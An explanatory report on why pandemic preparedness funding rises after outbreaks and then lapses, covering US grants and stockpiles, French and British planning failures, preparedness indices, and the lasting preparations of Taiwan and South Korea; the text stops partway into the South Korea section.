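Protection against epidemics needs constant upkeep, unlike a sound new encryption method, which needs little once it is in place, and nobody knows when the next dangerous virus will appear. SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, spread from China in 2003, and bird flu, swine flu and Ebola also alarmed governments before COVID-19 emerged at the end of 2019. Each time, money arrived after the outbreak had begun, and much of it ran out before the next one.

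### Panic and neglect

*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), a report by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, describes governments spending heavily on a serious outbreak and then failing to fund preparedness once the headlines move on. Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, called this pattern a cycle of "panic, neglect, panic, neglect" at a conference in Oxford in the spring of 2017. According to Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of 'panic and neglect,' says World Bank president*, he was explaining what had happened to a new World Bank fund for quick payments during outbreaks. Fifteen donors had shown interest when he first proposed the fund after Ebola, but only Japan and Germany were left by the time it was ready. Kim repeated the phrase that May in the press release announcing the report (World Bank, 2017).

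In 2016, the political scientists Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca described the same pattern, which they called a "fear-apathy cycle". They attributed it to people judging new dangers by remembered ones, as Meyer also found, and treating the worst case as either certain or impossible, with little in between. Ashley Fox, who studies the politics of health, applied their account to COVID-19. She points out that SARS died out partly because health workers worked hard to contain it, so anyone who took comfort from SARS in early 2020 had fallen for the prevention paradox.

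Money for outbreak preparedness rises and falls partly because people forget past outbreaks. Voters also reward relief more than preparation, and the way legislatures hand out emergency money would cause problems even if everyone remembered the last outbreak.

### How a budget produces the pattern

In the United States, Congress funds most preparedness through yearly budgets, which support permanent programmes, and emergency bills, called supplemental appropriations, which add money during a crisis. An emergency bill usually passes months after the outbreak begins and sets a date by which agencies must commit the money. Health departments can easily buy equipment with it but have more trouble hiring people, since they can offer a job only for as long as the grant lasts. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) argues that, for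 this reason, short-term supplements cannot sustain a workforce. The group lobbies for larger public health budgets, but the time limits on emergency grants support its argument.

Suppose a health department receives $6 million to spend within two years. It hires 30 disease investigators at $100,000 a year each. Each needs nine months of training, so the department has 30 trained investigators for 15 months and none afterwards. If the same $6 million were spread over ten years, the department could employ six investigators, who would be trained for all but the first nine months. If the next outbreak comes in year seven, the department with the two-year grant has to hire and train new investigators. The two-year grant is better only for fighting an outbreak already under way, which is usually why Congress approves the money.

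Emergency money can also hide cuts to the yearly budget. In January 2014, Congress cut the yearly grant for hospital preparedness by more than a quarter, to about $255 million. In September, a hospital in Dallas sent home a man with Ebola, and two of its nurses caught the disease after he returned. Congress then voted emergency money for hospitals, so total spending rose in the year after the cut.

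### Four bursts, 2003 to 2016

The table gives the emergency money that Congress voted for each outbreak, with an approximate conversion to 2025 dollars using American consumer prices.

| Outbreak | Emergency money | In 2025 dollars | Main purchases | How soon it faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | $16 million | $28 million | Federal disease control work | A single payment |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2005–2006 | $6.1 billion | $10 billion | Vaccine production, antiviral drugs, state planning | No new pandemic grants to states after 2006 |
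| H1N1 swine flu, 2009 | $7.65 billion | $11.5 billion | Vaccine, $1.4 billion for health departments | Health department grants over by mid-2011 |
| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion | $7.3 billion | Response in West Africa, hospital units, foreign laboratories | $510 million moved to Zika in April 2016 |

SARS led to very little American funding for preparedness, partly because Congress had just paid for a large expansion of public health after the anthrax letters of 2001. Its main legacy was the 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, which required every country to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. The rules came with no enforcement and no dedicated budget. The International Working Group on Financing Preparedness found that by 2014 only 64 countries said they had the required abilities, and 48 did not answer.

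The bird flu money came closest in the series to real preparation, because Congress approved it before the virus had spread easily among people anywhere. President Bush asked for $7.1 billion in November 2005, and Congress provided $3.8 billion that December and another $2.3 billion the following June. The health department used over $1 billion of it to help companies grow flu vaccine in cell cultures instead of hens' eggs. States received about $600 million for planning and exercises. In February 2009, two months before swine flu appeared, senators removed about $870 million in further pandemic flu funding from an economic stimulus bill, after critics mocked it as unrelated to jobs.

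Congress passed the largest of the four bills in June 2009, in response to swine flu. Companies delivered most of the vaccine after the autumn wave had peaked, which meant much of this money bought protection that came too late. Health departments hired people with their $1.4 billion and had to let many of them go when the grants ended.

After Ebola, Congress tried to avoid this by giving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nearly five years to spend $597 million on strengthening other countries' defences. In all, the United States committed $1 billion to helping 17 countries write and carry out preparedness plans, according to the working group. But when the Zika virus spread through the Americas in 2016, Congress took more than seven months to approve emergency funds. In the meantime, the administration paid for the response with preparedness money, taking $510 million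 from the Ebola funds and $44 million from the yearly grants to state health departments.

*Prosperity Hinges on Health Security* (Global Health NOW, February 2018) warned that the gains made after Ebola were at risk. The CDC was planning to scale back its work in 39 of 49 countries as the money ran out. Congress raised the yearly budget for this work from about $58 million to about $108 million, which prevented most of the planned cutbacks. The special funding for American hospitals that could treat Ebola patients was due to expire in May 2020.

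### The yearly grants

Local readiness in the United States depends more on two yearly federal grants than on emergency spending bills. One goes to 62 state, city and territorial health departments for laboratories, disease tracking and emergency planning. The other supports hospitals and the groups that coordinate them. The Government Accountability Office describes the grants as primary sources of federal money for public health and health care preparedness.

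| Grant | Early 2000s | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health departments | $940 million (2002) | $675 million | $735 million |
| Health departments, in 2025 dollars | $1,680 million | $840 million | $715 million |
| Hospitals | $515 million (2004) | $276 million | $307 million |
| Hospitals, in 2025 dollars | $880 million | $340 million | $300 million |

The conversions are rounded, and those for 2026 assume inflation of 3%. In real terms, the health department grant lost half its value between 2002 and 2020, and the hospital grant lost about 60%. Congress trimmed the grants in some years and left them flat in others, while inflation eroded their value. This kind of decline is easy to miss because in most years there is no cut to oppose.

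COVID-19 did not reverse the decline. Both grants rose after 2020, but prices rose faster, so each now buys about an eighth less than it did in 2020.

### Aid to other countries

International aid followed a similar course over a shorter period. Brookings' *Preparing for pandemics such as coronavirus* (2020) reports a study of donor spending on health work that benefits many countries at once, such as outbreak preparedness and research on neglected diseases. In 2017 prices, this spending rose from $5.9 billion in 2013, before the main Ebola epidemic, to $7.3 billion in 2015, mostly because of Ebola. By 2017 it had fallen to $7.0 billion. Its share of all health aid rose from 23% to 29%, then fell to 24%.

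Funding fell by only 4% after 2015. Its share of health aid fell more sharply, mainly because donors spent more on other health aid. These totals cover much more than epidemics. The study found that donors did not sustain the funding for pandemics, but funding for the whole category stayed almost a fifth above its level before Ebola.

A narrower count gives a much smaller sum. Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, writing in Think Global Health, estimated that donors gave $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness from 1990 to 2021. That is about $200 million a year and less than 1 percent of health aid. The estimates differ so much partly because preparedness is hard to define. A laboratory that tests for tuberculosis every day can also test for a new virus, so an accountant may record its funding under either tuberculosis or preparedness.

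Brookings cites 75 resurgences of malaria in 61 countries between the 1930s and the 2000s. Most followed the withdrawal of funding once the disease seemed to be under control.

### Two warnings before COVID-19

The working group that reported in May 2017 had 17 members from governments, banks, universities and business, and its chair was Peter Sands, a former bank chief executive. It estimated that better preparedness might cost less than $1 per person per year in countries whose health systems already worked reasonably well, and more elsewhere. To show what this could save, it collected estimates of the average yearly loss from pandemics:

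*Expected yearly loss = sum of (yearly chance of each kind of pandemic × damage it would do)*

The US National Academy of Medicine estimated the expected loss from pandemics at $60 billion a year, counting only economic damage. The economists Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers estimated about $80 billion a year in lost income, and $490 billion once they included the value of the lives lost. The Academy's commission also proposed that the world spend $4.5 billion a year on preparedness. That spending would pay for itself if it prevented 7.5% of the Academy's expected loss, or less than 1% of the largest estimate.

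A finance minister has reason to find these averages unpersuasive. Flu pandemics have come roughly every three or four decades, so a minister who serves for four years has perhaps a one in nine chance of seeing one. The minister has to fund preparedness in every budget, though a successor will most likely get the benefit. To address this, the working group proposed ways to make preparedness benefit governments sooner. It wanted the International Monetary Fund to include epidemic risk in its reviews of national economies, and the World Bank to consider preparedness when dividing cheap loans among poor countries.

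The second warning came in September 2019, about three months before the first known cases of COVID-19. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel set up by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), said in *A World at Risk* (2019) that the world was not prepared for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It warned that a pandemic like that of 1918 could kill 50 to 80 million people and cost nearly 5% of the world economy. The board estimated that most countries could reach an acceptable standard of preparedness for $1–2 per person per year. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives an average of $1.69, or about $85 million a year for a country of 50 million people. The board also cited an estimate that spending $1.9–3.4 billion a year on human and animal health systems would bring the world benefits of more than $30 billion.

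Countries did a great deal of planning between the two warnings. By April 2017, 37 countries had had an outside evaluation of their defences against outbreaks, and three had worked out the cost of fixing the gaps. By July 2019, 102 had been evaluated, 59 had written a national plan and 51 had costed one. Officials had done most of the work needed to decide what to buy, but no plan was fully funded.

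The quick-payment fund that Kim had struggled to finance was not working either. The board found that the fund's insurance paid out only after an outbreak had passed thresholds that were set too high. The fund released about $196 million for COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, when the virus had already spread around the world, and the World Bank closed it the following year.

Both warnings relied on the assumption that spending on the standard preparations would prevent much of the damage. COVID-19 gave some reason to doubt this. According to Think Global Health, researchers who compared countries found that the usual measures of preparedness, such as health care capacity, had little connection with how countries fared. Trust in government was more closely associated with infections and vaccine uptake. Laboratories may still be useful, since such measures record whether a country has one, not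 whether anyone acted on its results. But the finding makes a return of ten to one less certain than the warnings implied.

### After 2020

COVID-19 produced the largest burst of funding. Fan, Kim and colleagues estimate in *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* that donors and lenders provided $91.6 billion in health support for the pandemic from 2020 to 2023, mostly for the response. An expert panel advising the G20 group of large economies called for another $75 billion over five years to prepare for the next pandemic.

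The main new source of money is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022. It gives poorer countries grants for disease tracking, laboratories and health workers, and asks them to contribute their own money too. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds. It then sought $2 billion for 2025–2027, and by the end of October 2024 donors had pledged just under half, including up to $667 million from the outgoing American administration. The fund is better designed than the one it replaced, because it pays before an outbreak, but it is far smaller than the G20's experts had recommended.

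WHO members also negotiated a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025 without the United States. It is meant to give countries that share samples of a new virus a fair chance of receiving the vaccines made from them. Participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their production for WHO during a pandemic. Negotiators were supposed to present an annex with the rules for this exchange in May 2026, but it is still unfinished, and countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. The treaty will not oblige rich countries to pay any fixed amount for preparedness.

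American funding fell sharply in 2025. In late March, the federal health department announced it would take back about $11.4 billion in pandemic-era grants administered by the CDC. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) reports that $8.9 billion of this came from a programme for disease tracking and laboratories, which health departments also used for routine work. Courts blocked the cancellations in the states that sued, but the cases were still open at the end of the year. In August, the administration cancelled nearly $500 million in contracts for research on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies had produced fastest against COVID-19. The CDC lost about a quarter of its civilian staff between the 2024 and 2026 budget years. The United States also closed its main foreign aid agency and, in January 2026, left the WHO.

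Congress resisted part of this. The president had proposed cutting the CDC's budget roughly in half, but the law he signed in February 2026 gave the agency about $9.2 billion, almost the same as the year before. It kept the two preparedness grants and provided $1 billion for the national medical stockpile. McKillop and colleagues warn that stable funding will not quickly restore the lost capacity, because the people who knew how to use the money can leave even when the funding continues. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the administration has proposed $5.485 billion for the CDC's core programmes for 2027, a cut of about 40%, though some programmes would move to other agencies. The request gives no figure for the health department grant.

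### Is the phrase too simple?

In several cases, spending did not fall back to its earlier level after a panic. Yearly grants to American health departments, which grew because of the anthrax attacks, came to less than $100 million in 2001 and are still several times that despite later erosion. Donors' spending on shared health work stayed above its pre-Ebola level. The CDC's core budget remained between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, rose in 2022 and 2023, and has been roughly level since. Ebola also led to a permanent emergencies programme at the WHO and regular outside evaluations of countries' defences.

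Each crisis raises spending on outbreak preparedness, which later falls but stays above its earlier level. The part of the increase that lasts tends to be an organisation, a law or a line in the yearly budget, because abolishing these takes effort. Temporary posts and one-off grants end unless someone works to keep them.

Inflation weakens the objection, though. The CDC would need nearly $10 billion in 2026 to buy what $8 billion bought in 2021, so higher prices may account for most or all of the apparent rise since COVID-19.

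The phrase also only partly fits the latest cuts. When the health department took back the pandemic grants, it said that the pandemic was over and that Americans had moved on, which is neglect in the working group's sense. But the administration left the WHO because it objected to how the WHO had handled the pandemic, and it cancelled the mRNA contracts because it doubted that the vaccines worked well enough. The working group's remedies were meant for governments that lose interest, and they offer little protection against one that remembers the last outbreak well and draws a different lesson from it.

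## How pandemic stockpiles and plans lapsed before COVID-19

After bird flu and swine flu, governments used emergency money to pay for masks, ventilator designs and mobile hospitals. They also wrote plans and held exercises. By early 2020, much of this was no longer usable. Some supplies had run out or expired, and some projects and duties had passed to people with less reason to continue them. Some plans were written for a different disease, and nobody was responsible for carrying out some of the recommendations.

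### Masks that ran out or expired

The US government keeps emergency medical supplies in the Strategic National Stockpile, a network of warehouses. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by The Daily Wire, Congress paid in 2006 to add 104 million N95s, close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles. Officials sent out 85 million N95s during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* puts the total closer to 100 million.

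A federally backed task force and a trade association both advised the government to replace the N95 masks depleted from the federal stockpile, but it never did so on any scale, according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked*. The stockpile's managers had about $600 million a year and gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment, as The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports. The choice was defensible because hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, while almost nobody except governments buys smallpox vaccine, although in a pandemic every hospital needs masks at the same time.

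When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile had about 13 million N95s, according to Fortune (2020). The health secretary told senators that the country needed at least 300 million masks, and his department estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. The department placed its first bulk order on 12 March 2020 and larger ones on 21 March, too late for big deliveries before the end of April.

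N95 masks typically have a shelf life of about five years, so replacements bought in 2010 would themselves have needed replacing around 2015.

California lost its emergency supplies because it did not maintain them. In 2006 the state began a $200 million programme that included 50 million N95s, 2,400 portable ventilators, 21,000 patient beds and three mobile hospitals with 200 beds each, according to Symon (2020). The hospitals cost $18.3 million. In 2011, when the state had a large budget deficit, Governor Jerry Brown cut the $1.7 million set aside to refresh the hospitals' supplies and keep workers available to set them up, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*.

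The state gave most of the programme's supplies to local hospitals. Nobody maintained them, and the masks expired, as did all 21 million in the state's own emergency stockpile (CalMatters, 2020). Governor Gavin Newsom said in a March 2020 speech that nobody had unboxed or looked at 514 of the state's ventilators since 2011, and that many of the batteries were out of date (Rev, 2020). California handed out some of its expired masks after federal officials advised that many would still work. Companies refurbished old ventilators, but they had to do the work in a few weeks, although technicians could have done it at any time in the previous nine years.

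### Projects and duties that changed hands

In September 2010 the US government gave Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, $6.7 million to develop a ventilator that was cheap and easy to store and use, according to Nafziger's *BARDA funds cheap ventilators for horror scenarios* (2010). Newport designed a prototype that met the target price of $3,000, less than a third of the usual price. Covidien, a much larger company that already sold ventilators at market prices, then bought Newport before the government had received any machines. Constantine Cannon's *The Missing Ventilator Stockpile Was Not Inevitable*, a law firm's summary of two press investigations, treats this as a breakdown of the partnership between government and industry.

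Covidien asked to leave the contract in 2014, complaining that it was not profitable enough, and the government agreed. Some officials and rival companies suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to keep a cheap competitor off the market. Medtronic, which now owns Covidien, says the design could not have met the government's requirements at that price. Either way, the sale changed the supplier's incentives, because a large federal order that could have transformed Newport was, for Covidien, a minor contract for a machine that might undercut its own products.

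The government started again with Philips in 2014. Regulators approved the new ventilator in July 2019, and the health department ordered 10,000 that September. The contract gave Philips almost a year to produce the first one and two more years to finish the order, according to ProPublica. When the pandemic began, more than nine years after the Newport contract, the government had none of the cheap ventilators. A Philips manager offered to speed up delivery on 21 January 2020, but officials did not answer for nearly a month and a half. In April they negotiated a new contract at almost five times the original price for what congressional investigators considered essentially the same model, TribLive reports.

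In France, officials changed who was responsible for protecting health workers. The state had kept a large reserve of surgical masks, which mainly stop the wearer from infecting others, and of FFP2 masks, the European counterpart of the N95. The figures below come from a French Senate inquiry, National Assembly records, and the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin.

| Date | Masks counted | Number |
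|---|---|---|
| 2010 | All masks | 1 billion |
| 2011 | FFP2 | 700 million |
| 2016 | FFP2 | 700,000 |
| 2016 | Surgical | 750 million |
| 2018 | Surgical, still considered usable | 99 million |
| March 2020 | All masks | 110 million |

Officials justified running down the FFP2 stock with a 2011 opinion from the national public health council and a 2013 policy from the government's defence and security secretariat. The 2013 policy left employers, including hospitals, to decide which masks to keep for their staff. The Sénat inquiry called the officials' reading of both documents narrow and open to dispute, and a report by the Assemblée nationale also questioned the exclusion of health workers from the state reserve. Hospitals did not build up a reserve equivalent to the FFP2 stock the state had lost.

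François Bourdillon, who took charge of the reserve in 2016, told the Assemblée nationale that most of its surgical masks dated from 2005 to 2009 and some from 2002 or 2003. In 2018 he warned the health ministry that 63 million of the 99 million usable masks would expire in 2019 and another 30 million in 2020. Jérôme Salomon, the director general of health, told him to order 100 million masks if money allowed and to destroy those bought in the 2000s.

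Experts advising Bourdillon's agency had recommended a stock of one billion masks. Salomon did not want so many masks sitting unused, and after an exchange of emails the word "stock" in the experts' report became "need", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. He preferred a smaller reserve that the state could top up with new orders. The Assemblée nationale's report found that this plan did not allow enough for a failure of supply. France imported most of its masks from China, where the pandemic began. The Sénat inquiry blamed the shortage directly on Salomon's 2018 decision, but also on earlier choices.

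The experts had also suggested a way to keep masks from expiring: hospitals could use them up a year before their expiry date while the state bought new ones. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar rotation for the United States. Rotation works only up to a certain size:

*Largest stock that can rotate = masks used in a normal year × years before they must be used*

If hospitals normally used 40 million masks a year and had to use each one within four years, they could use and replace a stock of up to 160 million before any expired. Most of a billion-mask reserve would still expire, so the state would have to keep replacing the expired masks or pay factories to be ready to expand production.

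### A plan for a different disease

Britain's only national plan for a pandemic dated from 2011 and was meant for influenza. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, explains its assumptions. In the worst case the planners considered reasonable, half the population would fall ill, and 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For Britain's 2020 population, that means:

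*67 million people × 50% × 2.5% = 837,500 deaths*

The planners also assumed that nobody could contain a new flu virus, either where it emerged or when it reached Britain, so they planned mainly to cope with illness and death, including up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. Healthy people would carry on with their lives as far as possible and follow hygiene advice. The plan did not include mass testing, mass contact tracing or a legally enforced lockdown.

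Plans for flu were poorly suited to COVID-19, though officials had believed that a country ready for flu was ready for anything. Flu spreads so quickly that there is little time to trace contacts, and governments already had flu drugs and factories that could make a flu vaccine. Nobody had a drug or vaccine for a new coronavirus, although tracing and isolation had helped stop SARS. Britain had a separate programme for rare, deadly infections such as Ebola, which included testing, tracing and isolation, but officials had designed these measures for a few hundred people at most, too few for COVID-19.

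The British government tested its readiness for flu, the disease it had planned for, in October 2016 with Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation involving more than 950 people. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons, for example on the lack of spare capacity in hospitals and social care. Its report concluded that Britain's preparations were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

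### Recommendations with nobody responsible

Eight months before Cygnus, British health officials had rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. Public Health England's *Exercise Alice* (2016) describes a one-day discussion of MERS, a disease that killed more than a third of the people known to have caught it. In the scenario, three travellers return from Saudi Arabia with the virus, and the outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. Participants could not agree whether to quarantine contacts by law or ask them to isolate themselves.

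The report ends with a list of twelve actions for officials, including writing a briefing on South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak, comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation, planning how to expand laboratory testing, and creating a live system for tracking contacts. The column for who should carry out each action is blank.

Hallett confirms that the health department never allocated the actions. Its most senior civil servant told the inquiry that some had been partly carried out, but nobody completed the South Korean briefing or the quarantine plan. The department had also paused a study of quarantine in East Asia to free staff for other work. In September 2020 its review concluded that it could have started building testing systems earlier if it had understood Asian countries' responses better. The association representing local councils learned of Exercise Alice only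 in 2022, so until then it could not ask what had happened to the recommendations. Even if officials had completed all twelve actions, Britain would not have had mass testing, because the exercise was about a much smaller outbreak.

Assigning responsibility for the work did not ensure that it was finished either. In March 2017 the government set up a board to carry out the Cygnus work by early 2018. That August an official reported that the health department had not committed enough staff, and ministers later extended the deadline by a year. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. The finished work included a draft emergency law.

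Two former ministers told the inquiry that preparing for a no-deal exit had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about its supply chains. This work also increased stocks of medicines. Hallett acknowledges these benefits but points out that the flu programme would have missed its deadline anyway.

### The inquiry's conclusions and the government's response

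Hallett concludes that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic" and that its emergency planning system failed its citizens. She blames competing demands on staff, bureaucracy, the loss of knowledge when officials and ministers changed jobs, and secrecy about the results of exercises. Her report does not estimate how many deaths better preparation would have prevented. She agrees with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an epidemic of this size caused by an unknown virus.

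The UK government's response says that ministers "broadly" agree with the ten recommendations made by the UK COVID-19 Inquiry's chair, but they changed or rejected several of them (UK Government, 2025; Cabinet Office, *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response*, 2025).

| Inquiry's recommendation | Government's decision |
|---|---|
| A single ministerial committee for preparedness | Created in July 2024 |
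| The Cabinet Office should replace individual departments as the lead | Departments keep the lead but share it with the Cabinet Office |
| One UK-wide strategy for major emergencies | Several separate plans instead |
| A pandemic exercise at least every three years | Exercise held in autumn 2025 |
| Publish the findings of each exercise within three months | Up to 12 months |
| An independent body established by law | Panels of outside experts instead |

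The 2025 exercise, Pegasus, ran for three days in September and October and used an imaginary new enterovirus instead of flu (Parallel Parliament (2025)). In January, a minister said officials planned a further phase on recovery for the summer of 2026 and had promised a report for the following winter (Parallel Parliament (2026)), more than a year after the three main days. Until the report appears, outsiders cannot check whether each recommendation has someone responsible for it this time.

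The UK government replaced its 2011 flu plan in March 2026, after promising a new strategy for autumn 2025. In *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*, it promised new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, and bigger stocks of the chemicals and equipment that tests require. These would fill some of the gaps that Hallett identified, provided that later governments pay for their upkeep.

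### Would fuller stockpiles have helped?

Some people argue that better stocks would have changed little once the virus was spreading, and the figures partly support them. Even if the United States had replaced every mask it used in 2009, its 104 million N95s would have met only about 11 days of the demand officials expected in a severe pandemic. Former managers of the stockpile say they never meant it to supply the whole country for months, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2 Presidents, 2 Books, and the Origin and Intent*. By late November 2020 the stockpile held 142 million N95s, but the country was still short of supplies for the winter surge, Michigan Public (2020) reported.

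A stockpile only has to last until new supplies arrive. About seven weeks passed between the first bulk order in March 2020 and the end of April, when large deliveries were due. A demand of 3.5 billion masks a year is about 9.6 million a day. Over those seven weeks, the 13 million masks in the stockpile would have met less than 3% of demand, while 104 million would have met about 22%. With the larger stockpile, hospitals that were telling staff to wear one mask for days could have replaced masks more often. The extra masks would mainly have protected health workers and their patients, and done much less to slow the virus elsewhere.

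The case for more ventilators looks weaker in hindsight. In September 2020 the US health department cancelled orders for 38,000 because it no longer needed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). Some hospitals may still have had too few in April, but the lack of Newport's cheap machines probably caused fewer deaths than people feared at the time.

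The value of a stockpile also depended on advice about its use and on timely delivery. France's health minister, Olivier Véran, told senators that even with two billion masks in stock, the government would not have given them to the public, because recommendations at the time did not call for it. He regretted the shortage for health workers, however, Le Quotidien du Médecin reports. In Britain, the health department's top civil servant said that protective equipment never ran out nationally, but did in some places. More stock would have helped those places only if it could have reached them in time.

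Britain's lack of mass testing and tracing may have mattered more than any shortage of masks, because these measures can slow an epidemic before hospitals fill up. South Korea and Taiwan both expanded testing quickly in early 2020. Hallett's inquiry heard evidence that testing and tracing, combined with border restrictions and quarantine, could contain a coronavirus until a vaccine was available.

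### How well preparedness scores predicted deaths

The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on their health systems, compliance with international rules and exposure to risk. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but both later had high COVID-19 death rates. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries' scores on the index, and on the outside evaluations many had undergone, were not correlated with how quickly they detected COVID-19 or how many people died. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published studies reached similar conclusions, and some found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

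Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, defends the index by looking at a longer period. He compared major European Union countries and Britain using the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1, when one quantity falls in step as the other rises, to +1, when both rise in step. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between a country's score and its death rate was +0.52, so countries with better scores tended to have higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's creators would have expected.

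The early result may reflect where the virus arrived first more than it reflects preparedness. COVID-19 hit several rich, well-connected countries in western Europe before it spread widely in the east. Similarly, US states with better scores on two other indices had higher reported death rates at first, according to *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023). In the next period, a better score on one index was associated with fewer excess deaths (deaths above the normal level), but Boyce found no other significant links.

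Goldschmidt's later figure supports the index only modestly. A correlation of −0.55 means that the scores account for about 30% of the variation in death rates, and his sample is small and European. By July 2021, countries also differed in how many people they had vaccinated, so the index may have reflected differences in wealth or willingness to be vaccinated. The index's assessors also relied on public information, so they could find Britain's flu plan but not the unpublished report on Exercise Alice, with its column of unassigned actions.

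## Pandemic preparations that lasted: Taiwan, South Korea and vaccine research

A 2019 preparedness index ranked the United States first and South Korea ninth, according to *Why do democracies respond differently to COVID-19?*. Both countries detected their first COVID-19 case on about the same day in January 2020, yet by mid-March South Korea had done roughly 30 times as many tests per head. Taiwan, which has close travel links with China, had recorded only seven deaths by that summer. Taiwan and South Korea had each suffered an earlier coronavirus outbreak, and much of what they built afterwards still worked.

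### Taiwan after SARS

SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan in 2003. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) explains that local and central officials had overlapping powers. Several hospitals closed after the virus spread inside them, and others turned patients away.

Legislators then amended the Communicable Disease Control Act to give the health ministry sole power to declare an epidemic emergency. A command centre could then coordinate the other ministries. In 2005 the government merged several such centres into a permanent one, according to the Ministry of Health and Welfare's *2024 Taiwan Health and Welfare Report*. The act also makes the central health authority responsible for drills, training and stockpiles of protective equipment, including in years without an epidemic.

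The government also chose 22 to 25 hospitals to isolate patients with dangerous infections. Kao, Ko and colleagues (2017), in *Taiwan's Experience in Hospital Preparedness and Response for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, describe yearly inspections of the hospitals' negative-pressure rooms, which keep contaminated air from escaping. Each region listed reserve health workers, who were equal in number to 30% of these hospitals' staff and had to join annual drills. Officials used the network during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, they inspected hospitals without notice and found that patients waited too long to be isolated and that staff took incomplete travel histories.

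Taiwan faced budget pressure too. Officials cut the number of regional hospitals in the network from 25 in 2012 to six in 2014, though local authorities could keep others going. The isolation rooms were expensive and usually empty, and by 2017 some equipment needed replacing. Kao and colleagues, who were describing their own agency's work, still judged the network robust.

Taiwan required hospitals, local governments and the central government each to hold enough protective equipment for an estimated 30 days of an outbreak, and tracked the stock on a shared computer system. From 2011 the central government regularly sold its oldest items to hospitals and local authorities for everyday use and replaced them. Experts had suggested this kind of rotation in France. But a study published by the Taiwan CDC, the disease control agency, recommended cutting the reserves to the lower level in World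 Health Organization guidelines.

Most of these preparations came into use within four weeks. Most of the dates below come from Lin and colleagues. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* describes the virus screening, and *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* describes the care of the first patient.

| Date | Action | Preparation it relied on |
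|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Officials board flights from Wuhan to look for sick passengers | Airport fever checks dating from SARS |
| 5 January 2020 | Laboratories start testing sick travellers from Wuhan for 26 viruses | Existing tests, including those for SARS and MERS |
| 15 January | The government lists the new disease under the act | Amended law |
| 20 January | The command centre opens | Permanent centre and agreed chain of command |
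| 21 January | Doctors isolate the first patient, and officials trace contacts | Negative-pressure rooms |
| 24 January | The government bans mask exports | Mask reserves and stock tracking |

Taiwan had 44 million surgical masks and 1.93 million N95s before its first case, according to *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020). That was fewer than two surgical masks per person, so the public could have used up the stock in a week even after the government soon limited each person to two a week. The reserve mattered because it lasted until factories could make more. Officials took over the supply and paid for 60 production lines, and output rose from about 2 million masks a day in late January to 13 million in March.

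*Strategies for Supplying Personal Protective Equipment to Hospitals in Taiwan* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2022) found that hospitals used at least ten times as many N95s, gowns and protective suits from January to July 2020 as in the same period a year earlier. At ten times the usual rate, hospitals would use up a month's ordinary supply in three days.

Taiwan's response also reduced people's privacy. Officials linked health insurance records to travel records so that doctors could see where a patient had been, and they tracked people in quarantine through their phones. Lin and colleagues argue that officials had no legal basis for publishing the names of quarantined people who had travelled "unnecessarily".

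### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman returned to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS and visited three hospitals before anyone recognised it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Five patients infected 153 of the others (Kim, 2022, *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*), so finding each patient quickly was vital. But the country had no approved test for MERS. Private laboratories had to use kits sold only for research, and officials first had to find out which kits were accurate.

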